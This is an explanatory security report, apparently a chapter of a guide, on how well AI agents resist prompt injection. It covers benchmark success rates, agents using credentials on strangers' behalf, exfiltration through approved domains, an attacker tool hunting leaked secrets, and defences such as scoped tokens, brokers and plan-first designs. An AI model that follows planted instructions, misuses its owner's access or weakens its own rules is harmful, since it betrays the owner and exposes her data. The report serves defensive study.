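Reported success rates range from zero to more than 95%, and much of the spread comes from how researchers set up their tests. In one experiment, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 handed over a valuable resource, such as an API key, in 5.6% of runs. When the researchers instead asked the agents to use the resource on a stranger's behalf, the agents complied in 89.6% of runs. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker wanted, how the attack text reached the agent, how many attempts the attacker had and which harness the agent ran in.

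### A mailbox with nothing real in it

To test the freelance developer's assistant, researchers could fill a mailbox with invented correspondence and put a made-up password in one of the old messages. They would then give the agent an ordinary task, such as summarising the morning's mail, and plant an instruction in one of the new emails. The harness would run as usual, except that outgoing mail would go to a log instead of the internet. Afterwards, a program would search the log for the password. Since the password appears only in that old message, finding it in the log would show that the agent leaked it.

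UK Government BEIS's *CodeIPI* tests coding agents on samples that each pair a real bug to fix with an instruction planted in an issue, a code comment or a project's introductory file. It scores whether the agent resisted the instruction, whether it fixed the bug and whether it detected the attack.

Some outcomes can't be determined by searching the log, such as whether the agent used a server for the right person. Researchers often have another language model classify these runs, and it can make mistakes. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang et al., 2026) used a panel that decided by majority vote and judged that 83.6% of attacks aimed at obtaining credentials succeeded.

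### What a success rate leaves out

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal, counting only those the researchers could score. An agent that did nothing would have a rate of 0%, so careful researchers also report how much legitimate work the tested agents completed. The rate gives a leaked client list the same weight as a leaked publishing token, and it doesn't show how often anyone tries such an attack in practice.

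A success rate alone may not show whether the owner would have found out about the attack. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of malicious text planted in code repositories, reports both how often the attacks succeeded and how often agents raised an alert. When the user asked Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to prepare a project's environment, the attack succeeded in 5.6% of runs and the agent raised an alert in 38.9%. With a terse, vague version of the same request, the success rate stayed at 5.6%, but alerts fell to 13.9%.

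### Using the key without showing it

An agent may refuse to reveal an API key and still make calls with it for a stranger. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this resource hijacking in *Beyond Direct Access*, and they built ResourceHijackBench to test for it. A language model wrote 300 scenarios with three prompts each, and fixed rules removed duplicates and invalid cases. Every case ran on simulated services that recorded the agent's actions. The agents ran in OpenClaw with four models.

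The researchers then kept the resource, the attacker's goal and the tools the same, and changed only the request, so that the attacker asked for the resource itself or for control of it. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the four models. The category names come from theories of resources in psychology and sociology, which is why credentials appear under "condition".

| Category | Examples | Agent handed it over | Agent used it for the attacker |
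|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | API keys, tokens, repository permissions | 0.0–6.3% | 80.0–94.7% |
| Energy | Model quotas, cloud budgets | 0.0–6.1% | 79.3–93.9% |
| Knowledge | Private code, internal documents | 12.1–20.7% | 87.3–97.9% |
| Social and symbolic | Maintainers' identities, official accounts | 0.0–7.3% | 60.0–85.3% |
| Interaction | Company email, team chat, approvals | 2.0–7.4% | 58.0–96.0% |
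| Material | Processors, storage, machines for CI workflows | 0.0–5.4% | 55.3–82.4% |

The first row is the most relevant to credentials. GPT-5.5 never handed over a resource in that category, but it used one for the attacker in 94.7% of runs. Models seem to have learned to avoid revealing secrets, but not to avoid misusing the access those secrets give. A scanner that searches the agent's output for keys would miss nearly all of these attacks.

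The high rates also have a simpler explanation. In each case, the attacker's request reached the agent as a message from its user, whose requests it is supposed to carry out, and the basic set-up included no trusted statement of who was asking. The rates therefore apply to agents that strangers can message directly, like the ones that twenty researchers attacked on Discord. They don't show how often an instruction in an email would work. Zeng and colleagues' two live demonstrations also used agents that outsiders could message directly, and the researchers had deployed both agents themselves. An agent on Moltbook used its own API access to run a model evaluation for an outsider. Another, in a group on Lark, a workplace chat service, used its owner's processors to train a model for an outsider.

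ResGate, a defence that Zeng and colleagues designed, supports this explanation. It takes the requester's identity from the harness and lets strangers do no more than check a resource's status. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it cut the attack success rate from 84.1% to 23.6%, and the agent still completed 89.3% of the owner's tasks, compared with 90.4% without it. The remaining attacks succeeded because the model that screens requests misread what the attacker was asking for. ResGate examines only the opening request, so it would not stop an instruction hidden in an email that the owner had asked the agent to summarise.

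### Failing without refusing

An attack can fail without the agent recognising it. Zeng and colleagues sorted the failures by cause and counted refusals, requests for confirmation and similar responses as blocked for safety. Multiplying the share of failures in that category by each model's attack failure rate gives how often the model protected the resource on purpose.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Share of failures blocked for safety | Blocked for safety, as a share of all runs |
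|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.6% | 50.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.1% | 50.7% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 82.8% | 52.0% | 8.9% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 70.0% | 4.8% | 1.4% |

Gemini-3.5-Flash had the lowest attack success rate, but it also objected least often. In 83.3% of its failures, it never used the resource. A version that was better at finishing tasks might well have a higher attack success rate.

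The scoring may also have pushed the rates up. Programmed checks settled the clear cases and GPT-5.5 judged the rest. The researchers had "safe" verdicts checked a second time but describe no such check for "unsafe" ones, so they were more likely to correct runs wrongly scored as safe than runs wrongly scored as unsafe. Some rates depend on far fewer than the planned 150 runs, because the researchers excluded runs with technical errors. The confidence interval for Qwen3.8-Max on interaction resources, 57.2% to 80.4%, fits about 66 usable runs. None of these problems could explain a gap of 62 to 84 percentage points between how often agents used a resource and how often they handed it over.

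### A poisoned log on a supercomputer

Someone can hijack an agent without stealing a credential or exceeding a permission. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) defines hijacking for high-performance computing, where many scientists share one large machine. Under this definition, an agent is hijacked when something it reads during normal work causes it to act outside its assigned task, even though the user's account permits every action.

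Suppose a scientist belongs to two projects and asks an agent to find out why a job in the first one failed. The agent has to read the job's log, where an attacker has planted text that gets it to open the second project's files. This goes beyond what she asked for, but the machine has no record of her request, so its records just show a user opening files she is allowed to open.

This attacker never addresses the agent, unlike the stranger in ResourceHijackBench, and the agent works for its legitimate user throughout. Li's definition also covers an assistant that follows instructions in a planted email to forward mail. It fits most attacks on email and coding agents better than a definition based on stolen tokens.

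Li reports no tests or success rates. The paper sets out the problem, and its benchmark, TaskBound, is still in development. Each TaskBound scenario will pair a task with a written policy on what the task permits, and a program will check the agent's actions against the policy. Researchers need such a policy before they can count hijackings in Li's sense. Writing one is easy for "summarise this morning's mail" but much harder for "find out what is wrong with this simulation", because the user may not know in advance which files matter. Li leaves open how much the results will depend on what researchers decide each task permits.

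### Sixty-four turns at the office

*ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured attacks hidden in material an agent reads during ordinary work. Its 120 test cases cover five kinds of work: software engineering, finance, healthcare administration, law and running servers. The attack text was in a skill file, an email from a seemingly trusted colleague or a web page, with eight cases for each combination of work and channel.

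Each case was a 64-turn conversation. In the first 45 turns, the user asked general questions and had the agent read files, which gave it a normal working history. The agent encountered the attack between turns 46 and 48, when the user asked it to process email or compare sources. In the remaining turns, the user asked for documents, such as summaries and draft emails, where a secret might appear. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action.

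| Where the attack text was (all on OpenClaw) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kimi K2.5 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 20.0% | 37.5% | 45.0% | 52.5% | 60.0% |
| Email | 45.0% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 67.5% | 75.0% |
| Skill file | 55.0% | 72.5% | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.0% |
| All three together | 40.0% | 55.0% | 60.8% | 67.5% | 75.0% |

All five models were most vulnerable to attacks through skill files and least vulnerable to attacks through web pages. This order makes sense because agents are meant to follow their skills and have little reason to follow instructions on a web page. Add-ons that owners install therefore deserve more suspicion than sites their agents visit.

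In Wei and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded a credential or carried out a destructive action, while GPT-5.1 did each in 60% to 63% of the relevant cases. They call this a hard boundary, which seems too strong. If the cases were spread evenly over the five types of harm, there were 24 for each, and a model that forwarded credentials 12% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of forwarding none. Okta's researchers also got an agent running on Sonnet 4.6 to post a refresh token in a chat. In Wei and colleagues' tests, the model leaked other data in 65% of the cases that tested for it.

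The researchers also compared three web pages that looked alike but worded the attack differently. The model checked other sources when the attack was worded as an order, but accepted the same content when it was worded as a statement of fact. Three cases are very few, but larger experiments with false reports about a mailbox had similar results.

Wei and colleagues ran every case three times and recorded the majority outcome. Using the majority gives steadier numbers but understates how often an attacker who can retry would succeed. An attack that works one time in five has about a 10% chance of succeeding in at least two of three runs, but a 49% chance of succeeding at least once.

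### Four rates for one test

Published success rates for IssueTrojanBench, a test of malicious bug reports, include 79.2%, 66.5%, 41.1% and 84.8%, all from the same 4,176 runs. Singh, Yang and Chen's *IssueTrojanBench* (2026) gives an overall rate of 66.5%, which is 2,776 successes according to Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*. The headline figure of 79% in Vaughan's *IssueTrojanBench* (2026) covers only one harness, OpenAI's Codex Desktop.

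The researchers tested six combinations of three models and three harnesses. Vaughan lists two combinations for each harness, but that would make the overall rate about 62%, which doesn't match the published rate. Hyrax (2026), a blog post on the same results, reports that the researchers also ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Cursor, which gives Codex Desktop two combinations, Cursor three and Claude Code one. All the published rates are consistent with this count. The GPT-5.4 figure below is calculated from the other figures, and the Codex Desktop and Cursor averages both give the same value.

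| | Codex Desktop | Cursor | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 84.8% | 84.8% | |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.6% | 73.6% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Average | 79.2% | 66.5% | 41.1% |

Each model has the same rate in every harness that ran it. Codex Desktop's average is higher than Claude Code's only because it ran more vulnerable models, so the harness averages don't show which product is safer.

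The success rate also depended on the attacker's goal. Instructions to install an attacker's package succeeded in 96.6% of runs, and instructions to weaken the agent's own rule files in 84.7%. Instructions to install a script that would keep running later succeeded in 59.8%, and instructions to overload the computer in 24.9%. The researchers didn't test credential theft directly, but a malicious package can take a developer's tokens once it is installed, as happened in the Nx attack. Installing packages is also a normal part of fixing bugs, so little distinguishes the attacker's request from ordinary work.

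The 4,176 runs provide much less evidence than 4,176 independent tests would. The researchers derived all 696 malicious issues from six real ones in two projects and gave the agents one task prompt. According to Vaughan, five of the six ways of delivering the attack had the same success rate, 72.2%, and changes of language, capitalisation or position made no difference. Many of the runs therefore repeated nearly the same experiment. The results show convincingly that these attacks worked on these models, but attacks derived from a seventh issue in another project might give quite different results.

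### One attempt, fifteen attempts, two hundred

AI companies publish results from their own injection tests in system cards, and some include the success rate over repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. Under this assumption, a low per-attempt success rate gives little protection to a mailbox that anyone can write to a hundred times.

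The published results rise more slowly than that. The figures below for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. The figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from the Opus 5 system card, as quoted in Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
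|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The main reason is probably that some targets are much easier than others. If an attack always works in five of 100 test scenarios and never in the other 95, it succeeds in 5% of them whether it is tried once or 100 times in each. The formula predicts 99.4% for 100 attempts. When the chance of success varies between scenarios, applying the formula to the average overstates the chance that repeated attempts will succeed.

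Real attackers can also succeed more often than the formula predicts, because they can learn from each failure and write a better email the next time. But the owner may notice the first attempt and block the attacker. The formula is useful as a warning that a single-attempt rate understates the risk, but it is a poor way to calculate how large the risk is.

If an attacker doesn't care whose mailbox he gets into, he can send one email to each of 10,000 mailboxes. At an average success rate of 0.2%, he can expect 20 successes, whether or not the outcomes are independent. The actual number may be far from 20 because many owners use the same model and harness, so the same email may fail everywhere or work on many mailboxes at once.

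Safeguards around the model lower the success rate, but in these tests the agent's task made more difference. Anthropic's safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. VentureBeat also reports that the same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without the safeguards.

The Opus 5 card also compares Opus 5 with rival models on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% against Opus 5. Anthropic chose which results to publish, but the gap is large. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. The headline overstates this result because, if each scenario counts as one independent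 trial, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. Anthropic ran its agent safety tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production. The announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), makes the slightly stronger claim that the model is more resistant. According to the card's summary, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested and is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. This matters most when an attacker has taken over the owner's account. Anthropic released the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2,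 Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### GPT-5.5 in three tests

Putting all these rates in one list would not show which agent is safest. Three groups of researchers have tested GPT-5.5, and their results illustrate the problem.

| Test | What the attacker did | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResourceHijackBench | Asked the agent to hand over a resource | 5.6% |
| *Beyond the Payload*, in Codex | Planted text in a repository; the user asked for a bug fix | 15.0% |
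| Gray Swan's benchmark | Planted instructions, with up to 15 attempts | 20.8% |
| *Beyond the Payload*, in Codex | Planted text in a repository; the user asked the agent to run the tests | 45.0% |
| ResourceHijackBench | Asked the agent to use a resource for him | 89.6% |

*Beyond the Payload* found that changing only the owner's request tripled the attack success rate. When the owner asks the agent to run the tests, it executes the file that contains the attack, whereas an agent asked to fix a bug may only read that file or never open it.

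The studies also differ in how much effort went into the attacks. Wei and colleagues refined their attack texts against leading models until they worked, while Singh and colleagues varied one set of instructions without adapting it to the agents' responses. A fixed set of attacks also tends to look weaker with each new model, since developers can train against published attacks. A falling success rate on an old test may therefore reveal little about how well a new attack would work. The safest comparisons are between rows of the same experiment, where the researchers changed one thing and kept the rest the same.

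### How much the harness adds

Two of the studies ran GPT-5.4 in more than one harness and reached opposite conclusions about whether the harness affects an attack's success. In IssueTrojanBench, it made no difference. According to Vaughan, in the 1,400 runs where an attack failed, the model refused outright in 82.9% and distrusted the source of the instruction in the rest. The harness's own protections stopped none of the attacks. In *Beyond the Payload*, when the user asked the agent to run the tests, the attack succeeded in 51.3% of runs in Codex and 11.8% in OpenCode, an open-source harness.

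The agent in OpenCode raised an alert in 2.9% of those runs, compared with 10.3% in Codex, so it was probably not better at recognising the attack. OpenCode may run tests in a way that exposes the agent to less of the planted text. In IssueTrojanBench, by contrast, the malicious issue was the task itself, so every harness had to show it to the model. A harness can apparently change how often an attack reaches the model, even if it has little effect once the model complies.

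ClawSafety's evidence that the harness affects safety is weaker than its abstract suggests. Wei and colleagues base this conclusion on attack success rates against Claude Sonnet 4.6 of 40.0% on OpenClaw, 45.8% on NemoClaw and 48.6% on Nanobot, but differences of this size could easily arise by chance with so few cases. The NemoClaw and Nanobot percentages also fit 24 cases per channel rather than the 40 used on OpenClaw, although the paper's total number of runs implies that all three were tested on the full set. If the researchers used only some of the cases on NemoClaw and Nanobot, their choice of cases may explain part of the difference.

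NemoClaw adds controls on network traffic and file access to OpenClaw, but it did not lower the attack success rate. The scoring may explain this, because an attack could count as successful once a secret appeared in a draft email, before anything had left the machine for a network control to block.

In ResourceHijackBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used the resource for the attacker in 84.1% of runs on OpenClaw and 72.3% on Codex, with enough runs that chance is unlikely to explain the results. But Zeng and colleagues ran Codex with approval prompts turned off and full access to the test machine. Their result shows how Codex's other features affect the model. They did not measure how many attacks an owner would have stopped if Codex had asked for approval first.

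## Which defences limit the damage, and what do they leave open?

No known training method reliably stops a model from following a stranger's instructions, so an owner has to plan for that failure. Some defences make it less likely. Others limit what the agent can reach, where it can send data, or how long a stolen token works. All of them cost money or reduce convenience, and a defence that prevents the theft of a token may do nothing to prevent its misuse.

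### Training and filters

AI companies train models to give the owner's request priority over text that arrives through a tool. Many also add a filter, often a second model, that checks pages and emails for planted instructions before the agent reads them. Attack success rates have fallen across Anthropic's recent models, which suggests that training helps. But developers usually test defences against existing attacks, while a real attacker can study a defence and write a new attack for it.

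*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested new attacks on twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

A filter also has to finish before the agent acts, but the warning from Manus came too late. A strict filter blocks legitimate mail, and an email like the one from "Dan" contains nothing that a filter would flag as suspicious. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) holds that "guardrails alone are insufficient", according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

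### Narrow tokens that expire soon

The service enforces a token's scope even when the model has been misled, so a narrower token would have saved PocketOS's database. An expiry time makes a stolen copy useless after an hour or a day. Fisher's NIST post *Back to the Future* (2026) recommends giving a short-running agent equally short-lived credentials that cover only what it needs, according to @IT's Japanese report *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*.

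Few owners scope an agent's token narrowly. In *Remove standing access before AI agents exploit it*, Ramnath (2026) argues convincingly that this is because someone would have to foresee every job the agent will do. In his example, a service account starts with read access to a test database. It then gains write access for a new workflow, a credential for the build system and a key for monitoring the live service. Each addition makes sense, but nobody approved the combined access. Ramnath writes for 1Password, which sells tools for this problem.

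The freelance developer faces the same trade-off. If her assistant's token covers one repository, the assistant fails the first time she asks about another, and after a few such failures she may well tick every box. She can also restrict the token only as far as the service allows. OAuth, the protocol behind most consent screens, has an extension called Rich Authorization Requests that lets a program request permission for one specific action, such as paying a fixed sum to a named account. The extension works only where the service supports it.

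Token expiry does little to stop an agent that is following instructions in a hostile email, because the harness keeps supplying valid tokens until the session ends.

### Tokens tied to one program

DPoP, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2023, stops a token from working for anyone who has only a copy of it. The program that requests a token creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The service links the token to the public key. With every later request, the program signs a short statement containing the request's address, the time and a number it has not used before. The service checks this signature, which a thief who has only the token can't produce.

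Binding a token to a private key with DPoP would stop someone who found the token in a public log from using it. It would do less against malware like the LiteLLM script, which copied whole files and could have taken an unprotected private key along with the token. Keeping the key in a security chip prevents copying, but a program on the same machine may still be able to get the chip to sign requests. DPoP also can't prevent misuse by a hijacked agent, because the agent itself holds the key. Many credentials that developers use, including GitHub's personal access tokens and most API keys, are still plain bearer tokens.

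In September 2026 NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens, written with the US cybersecurity agency CISA. They cover token lifetimes, revocation, logging and the reuse of stolen tokens, according to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026). They mainly address tokens that a service signs with a private key, so plain API keys, the kind developers paste into configuration files, fall outside their main scope.

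### Keeping the token away from the agent

A credential broker is a separate service that holds the secret and attaches it to approved requests, so the agent never sees it. Anthropic described one in October 2025 for the web version of Claude Code. The agent works on an isolated machine with a credential that is valid only at Anthropic's proxy. When the agent pushes code, the proxy checks this credential and the branch the push would change. It then adds the real GitHub token and forwards the request.

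Products called credential brokers can work differently. 1Password's Credential Broker, as Ramnath describes it, checks the identity of a job and then gives the job a credential for as long as it runs. No credential remains for an intruder to find after the job ends, but the agent may be able to read and leak the credential while the job runs.

A true broker prevents credential theft but not misuse. Suppose a hostile email causes the developer's assistant to copy a private file into a public issue. The assistant makes one request to read the file and another to post the text, and the broker attaches her token, which permits both. In ResourceHijackBench, agents used credentials on a stranger's behalf far more often than they disclosed them.

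The broker can apply stricter rules, such as refusing to read private repositories during a session that posts in public, but someone has to write those rules for each kind of task. At a minimum, the broker must check each request's destination before adding the secret. Otherwise, a steered agent could address a request to the attacker's server, and the broker would send the secret there. A broker also holds many secrets in one place, which makes it a valuable target.

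### Limits on where data can go

The harness or the operating system can restrict an agent to contacting only the addresses on a list. This limits where a private file or token can be sent, and the wording of an email can't change the list because the model doesn't enforce it. The restriction makes an agent much less useful for research, since it can't open unlisted sites. A coding agent also needs access to package registries, where attackers publish packages too.

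Attackers can still receive stolen data through an approved site. EchoLeak worked through an approved Microsoft service, and the firewall around GitHub's Copilot had to allow GitHub. In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed a similar problem in Claude's tool for running code. The tool's default list of approved sites included Anthropic's own servers, which also store files for customers. Rehberger's planted instructions supplied an attacker's API key, so the agent uploaded the victim's data to the attacker's account on those servers. A proxy could have caught this by checking each request's account as well as its destination, but it would have to read encrypted traffic.

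### One hostile email, four set-ups

Suppose the freelance developer asks her assistant to summarise the morning's mail and copy any bug reports into the issues of her public repository. One email contains hostile instructions, and the model follows them. Assume also that the agent runs on a separate machine with none of her SSH keys or browser sessions, so that the example compares only limits on its access tokens and its network access. Otherwise, the agent could use the shell to get around most of these limits.

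The broad tokens from the earlier example let the agent read and send mail and change code in all twelve repositories. The task-scoped tokens let it read mail and write issues in the public repository. The agent holds these tokens itself, and they expire after an hour. In the last row, the agent can contact only the mail provider and GitHub.

| Set-up | Can the email reveal the token? | Read a private repository? | Send mail out? | Keep access after the session? |
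|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad tokens in the environment | Yes | Yes, all eleven | Yes, from her address | Yes, until she revokes them |
| Broker holding the same tokens | No | Yes, all eleven | Yes, from her address | Not with the tokens, but a changed build script would remain |
| Task-scoped tokens | Yes | No | Not from her address, but the agent can upload what it has read to any site | For the rest of the hour |
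| Task-scoped tokens, restricted outgoing traffic | Only by posting it on GitHub | No | Not from her address, but the agent can post what it has read in a public issue | Only if it posted the token, and then for the rest of the hour |

The broker protects the token completely but leaves the private repositories exposed, while the narrow token protects the repositories but can itself be stolen. She could combine these defences by having a broker hold the task-scoped tokens and by restricting network traffic. This would protect both the token and the private code, but the agent could still copy a client's email or a six-digit login code into a public issue. No token or network setting can prevent that, because the task requires the agent to read mail and post in public.

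### Planning before reading

To close that gap, the software around the model has to distinguish actions the owner requested from those that come from instructions in an email. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that does this.

Suppose the developer writes, "Send Anna the invoice she asked for in her last email."

1. A first model sees only this sentence, not the mailbox. It writes a short program that finds Anna's last email, gets the invoice number from it, fetches that invoice and sends it to Anna.
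2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the invoice number.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each piece of data with its source and the people who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a written policy, and it stops the call or asks the owner if they conflict.

If Anna's email also contains an order to forward the whole mailbox, the order has no effect, because the first model finished writing the program without seeing that order. The email can still name the wrong invoice, and the policy then determines whether Anna may receive that file.

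On the AgentDojo test suite, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security (67% in an earlier version of the paper), compared with 84% for the same agent without the defence. The defence also used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

The provable guarantee is only that the interpreter enforces the policies, so a careless policy gives little protection. It doesn't cover what the agent tells the owner, so a hostile email can still produce a false summary. Some tasks also need a plan that depends on a stranger's text. A coding agent can't know which files to change until it has read the bug report, so a program written beforehand would have to leave nearly every choice open.

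Later designs try to relax this restriction. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) lets the model choose each step as it goes. Ordinary software tracks whether untrusted text has influenced the model and, if so, blocks sensitive tool calls. This suits tasks that can't be planned in advance, but the agent loses its most useful tools once it has read an email containing untrusted text.

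*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), by Foerster and colleagues, applies advance planning to agents that operate a screen. The planning model writes out every branch it might need before it sees any page. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, this kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, compared with about 92% for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The researchers also found a new weakness, in which a page with misleading buttons steers the agent into the wrong branch of the plan, although it can't add a step.

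### Fifty prompts a day

The simplest way for an agent to tell its owner's wishes from a stranger's is to ask the owner. Approval prompts work well when they are rare and show exactly what the agent will do. But coding agents often ask for approval many times an hour, and Cybernews notes that developers may stop checking each command after too many interruptions.

An owner who answers fifty approval prompts on each of 250 working days, and faces one attack in that time, has to recognise one bad request among 12,500. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts. That figure means people are used to clicking yes, though it doesn't prove they are careless, since most requests are harmless.

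According to @IT, NIST compares this with the fatigue people develop when a login app keeps asking them to confirm. It adds that reflexive approval weakens accountability, because the record shows that a human agreed to something she may not have read. As an alternative, NIST points to work on a "flight plan", in which the owner approves a range of actions in advance and software stops the agent if it leaves that range.

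Isolation can also reduce the number of permission prompts. In its own use, Anthropic found that confining Claude Code to certain files and network addresses cut prompts by 84%, because commands that could do little harm no longer needed approval. The owner can then focus on actions that are hard to undo, such as writing to a new recipient, publishing a package, making a repository public or creating a credential.

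Attackers can also imitate the prompts. MCP lets a tool prompt the user for information during a task, and a malicious tool could use this to request a password. The protocol's documentation tells developers not to request sensitive information this way.

### Whose name should the agent act under?

An agent can log in under its own identity or its user's. Security specialists disagree about which is safer, and the choice affects what the agent can access and what an investigator can find out later.

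Advocates of separate identities for agents mostly stress audit and revocation. When an agent uses a person's token, its actions appear under that person's name, and cancelling the token may lock the person out too. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Ariel Parnes (2026), who works for the security company Mitiga, argues for giving each agent its own credential that a company can revoke separately. The security vendor Adversa AI advises companies to "never inherit human sessions wholesale".

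The argument for having an agent use the user's identity is that the agent then has only the user's rights. Suppose a company gives its agent an account that can read the payroll. An intern who can't read it asks the agent about salaries. The payroll service checks the agent's rights, which are sufficient, and returns the answer. If the agent had used the intern's token, the service would have refused. Hardy's compiler at Tymshare had the same problem when it used its own rights to overwrite a billing file that the user couldn't write to.

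Let U be the set of actions the user may take and A the set the company allows the agent to take. An agent with its own identity can do anything in A, regardless of which user is asking. If it uses the user's token instead, it can do anything in U that the token's scope permits. The safest limit is U ∩ A, the actions allowed to both, but a service can enforce this only if it can identify both the user and the agent.

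The protocols already allow for this. An IETF standard on token exchange (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes impersonation from delegation. A program that impersonates a user is "indistinguishable" from her to the service. With delegation, the program acts on her behalf and the token names both of them. Delegation therefore addresses both sides of the dispute, provided that the service reads both names and applies both limits, but many services record only one name.

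Products are moving towards separate identities for agents, which makes the cap more important. According to Hyrax's *Agentjacking and the Identity Gap Your IAM Doesn't Cover* (2026), a vendor's blog post that relies on secondary sources, Anthropic's Claude Tag for Slack has its own service account with rights that depend on the channel. Previously, agents working in a user's session appeared in logs as that user. If the rights depend only on the channel, the company has to make sure that everyone in the channel is allowed to see whatever the agent can see.

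The cap does very little for the freelance developer, because her own rights include everything in her accounts. A separate identity would help her more. She could register a GitHub account for the assistant and invite it only to the public repository. That account would also show which work the assistant did. Her mailbox is harder to separate, since an assistant that manages her mail has to read the mail sent to her. Whether the assistant uses her identity or its own, an email can still steer it within the rights it has.

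### Five minutes from search to vault

A narrow scope and a quick response matter more when the thief also has an agent. ARTEX is an open-source framework that uses language-model agents to run penetration tests, which are attacks an organisation authorises to find its own weaknesses. The GitHub user Autumn-27 published it in July 2026, and attackers were using it within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

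On 5 November, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reported that attackers were using ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets, which are passwords for programs instead of people. In the fastest case, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), an article sponsored by GitGuardian, the agent searched public GitHub, found a secret and used it to log in to a company's Microsoft cloud as the application. Five minutes after the search began, it was taking data from Azure Key Vault, where the company kept other keys and passwords. A batch of its requests had failed because they used the wrong version of the vault's interface, but about 28 seconds later the agent had corrected the version and succeeded.

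Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that this case is a single observation, not an average. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says that Microsoft attributed the case to agentic software in general and did not name ARTEX, although most reports link the case to it.

The five minutes also start at the search, by which time the secret may have been public for an hour or for years. The owner therefore has five minutes plus however long it takes someone to look. GitGuardian's own experiment suggests that looking is quick. Its researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated repository and pointed an ARTEX agent at it. The agent began searching for secrets within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt asked only for a general security assessment. It found eight of the nine in every run in which it investigated, including a cloud key that the developer had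 deleted in the next commit. The model refused to use what it found, so the experiment measures only discovery.

The attack would be over before a company revoked the leaked keys in a weekly maintenance window, or before a developer read her alerts a few hours later. Even a token that expires in an hour would have stayed valid for twelve times as long as the attack lasted. Revocation has to be automatic to stop an attack this fast. GitHub already revokes its own tokens when it finds them in public repositories, but it has to recognise them first, and most of the tokens exposed in the Nx attack still worked a day later.

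Microsoft recommends managed identities where the service supports them. They let an application prove its identity to the cloud platform without a password in its code, which is safer because there is no secret to leak. Narrow rights would also have helped, because the agent would have gained much less from an application that couldn't open the vault.

Companies can also plant decoy credentials, which open nothing and alert the owner to any attempt to use them. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* reports that Microsoft saw less attack traffic and more precise detection where defenders used decoys. An agent that tries every secret it finds is especially likely to be caught this way, at least until attackers make it more selective.

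### After a leak

Most people's first reaction to a hacked account is to change the password. That doesn't cancel most of the credentials an agent uses.

| Credential | After she changes the account's password | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Browser session cookie | Often stops working, depending on the service | Signing out of all sessions |
| Google refresh token that includes Gmail access | Stops working | Removing the app's access also works |
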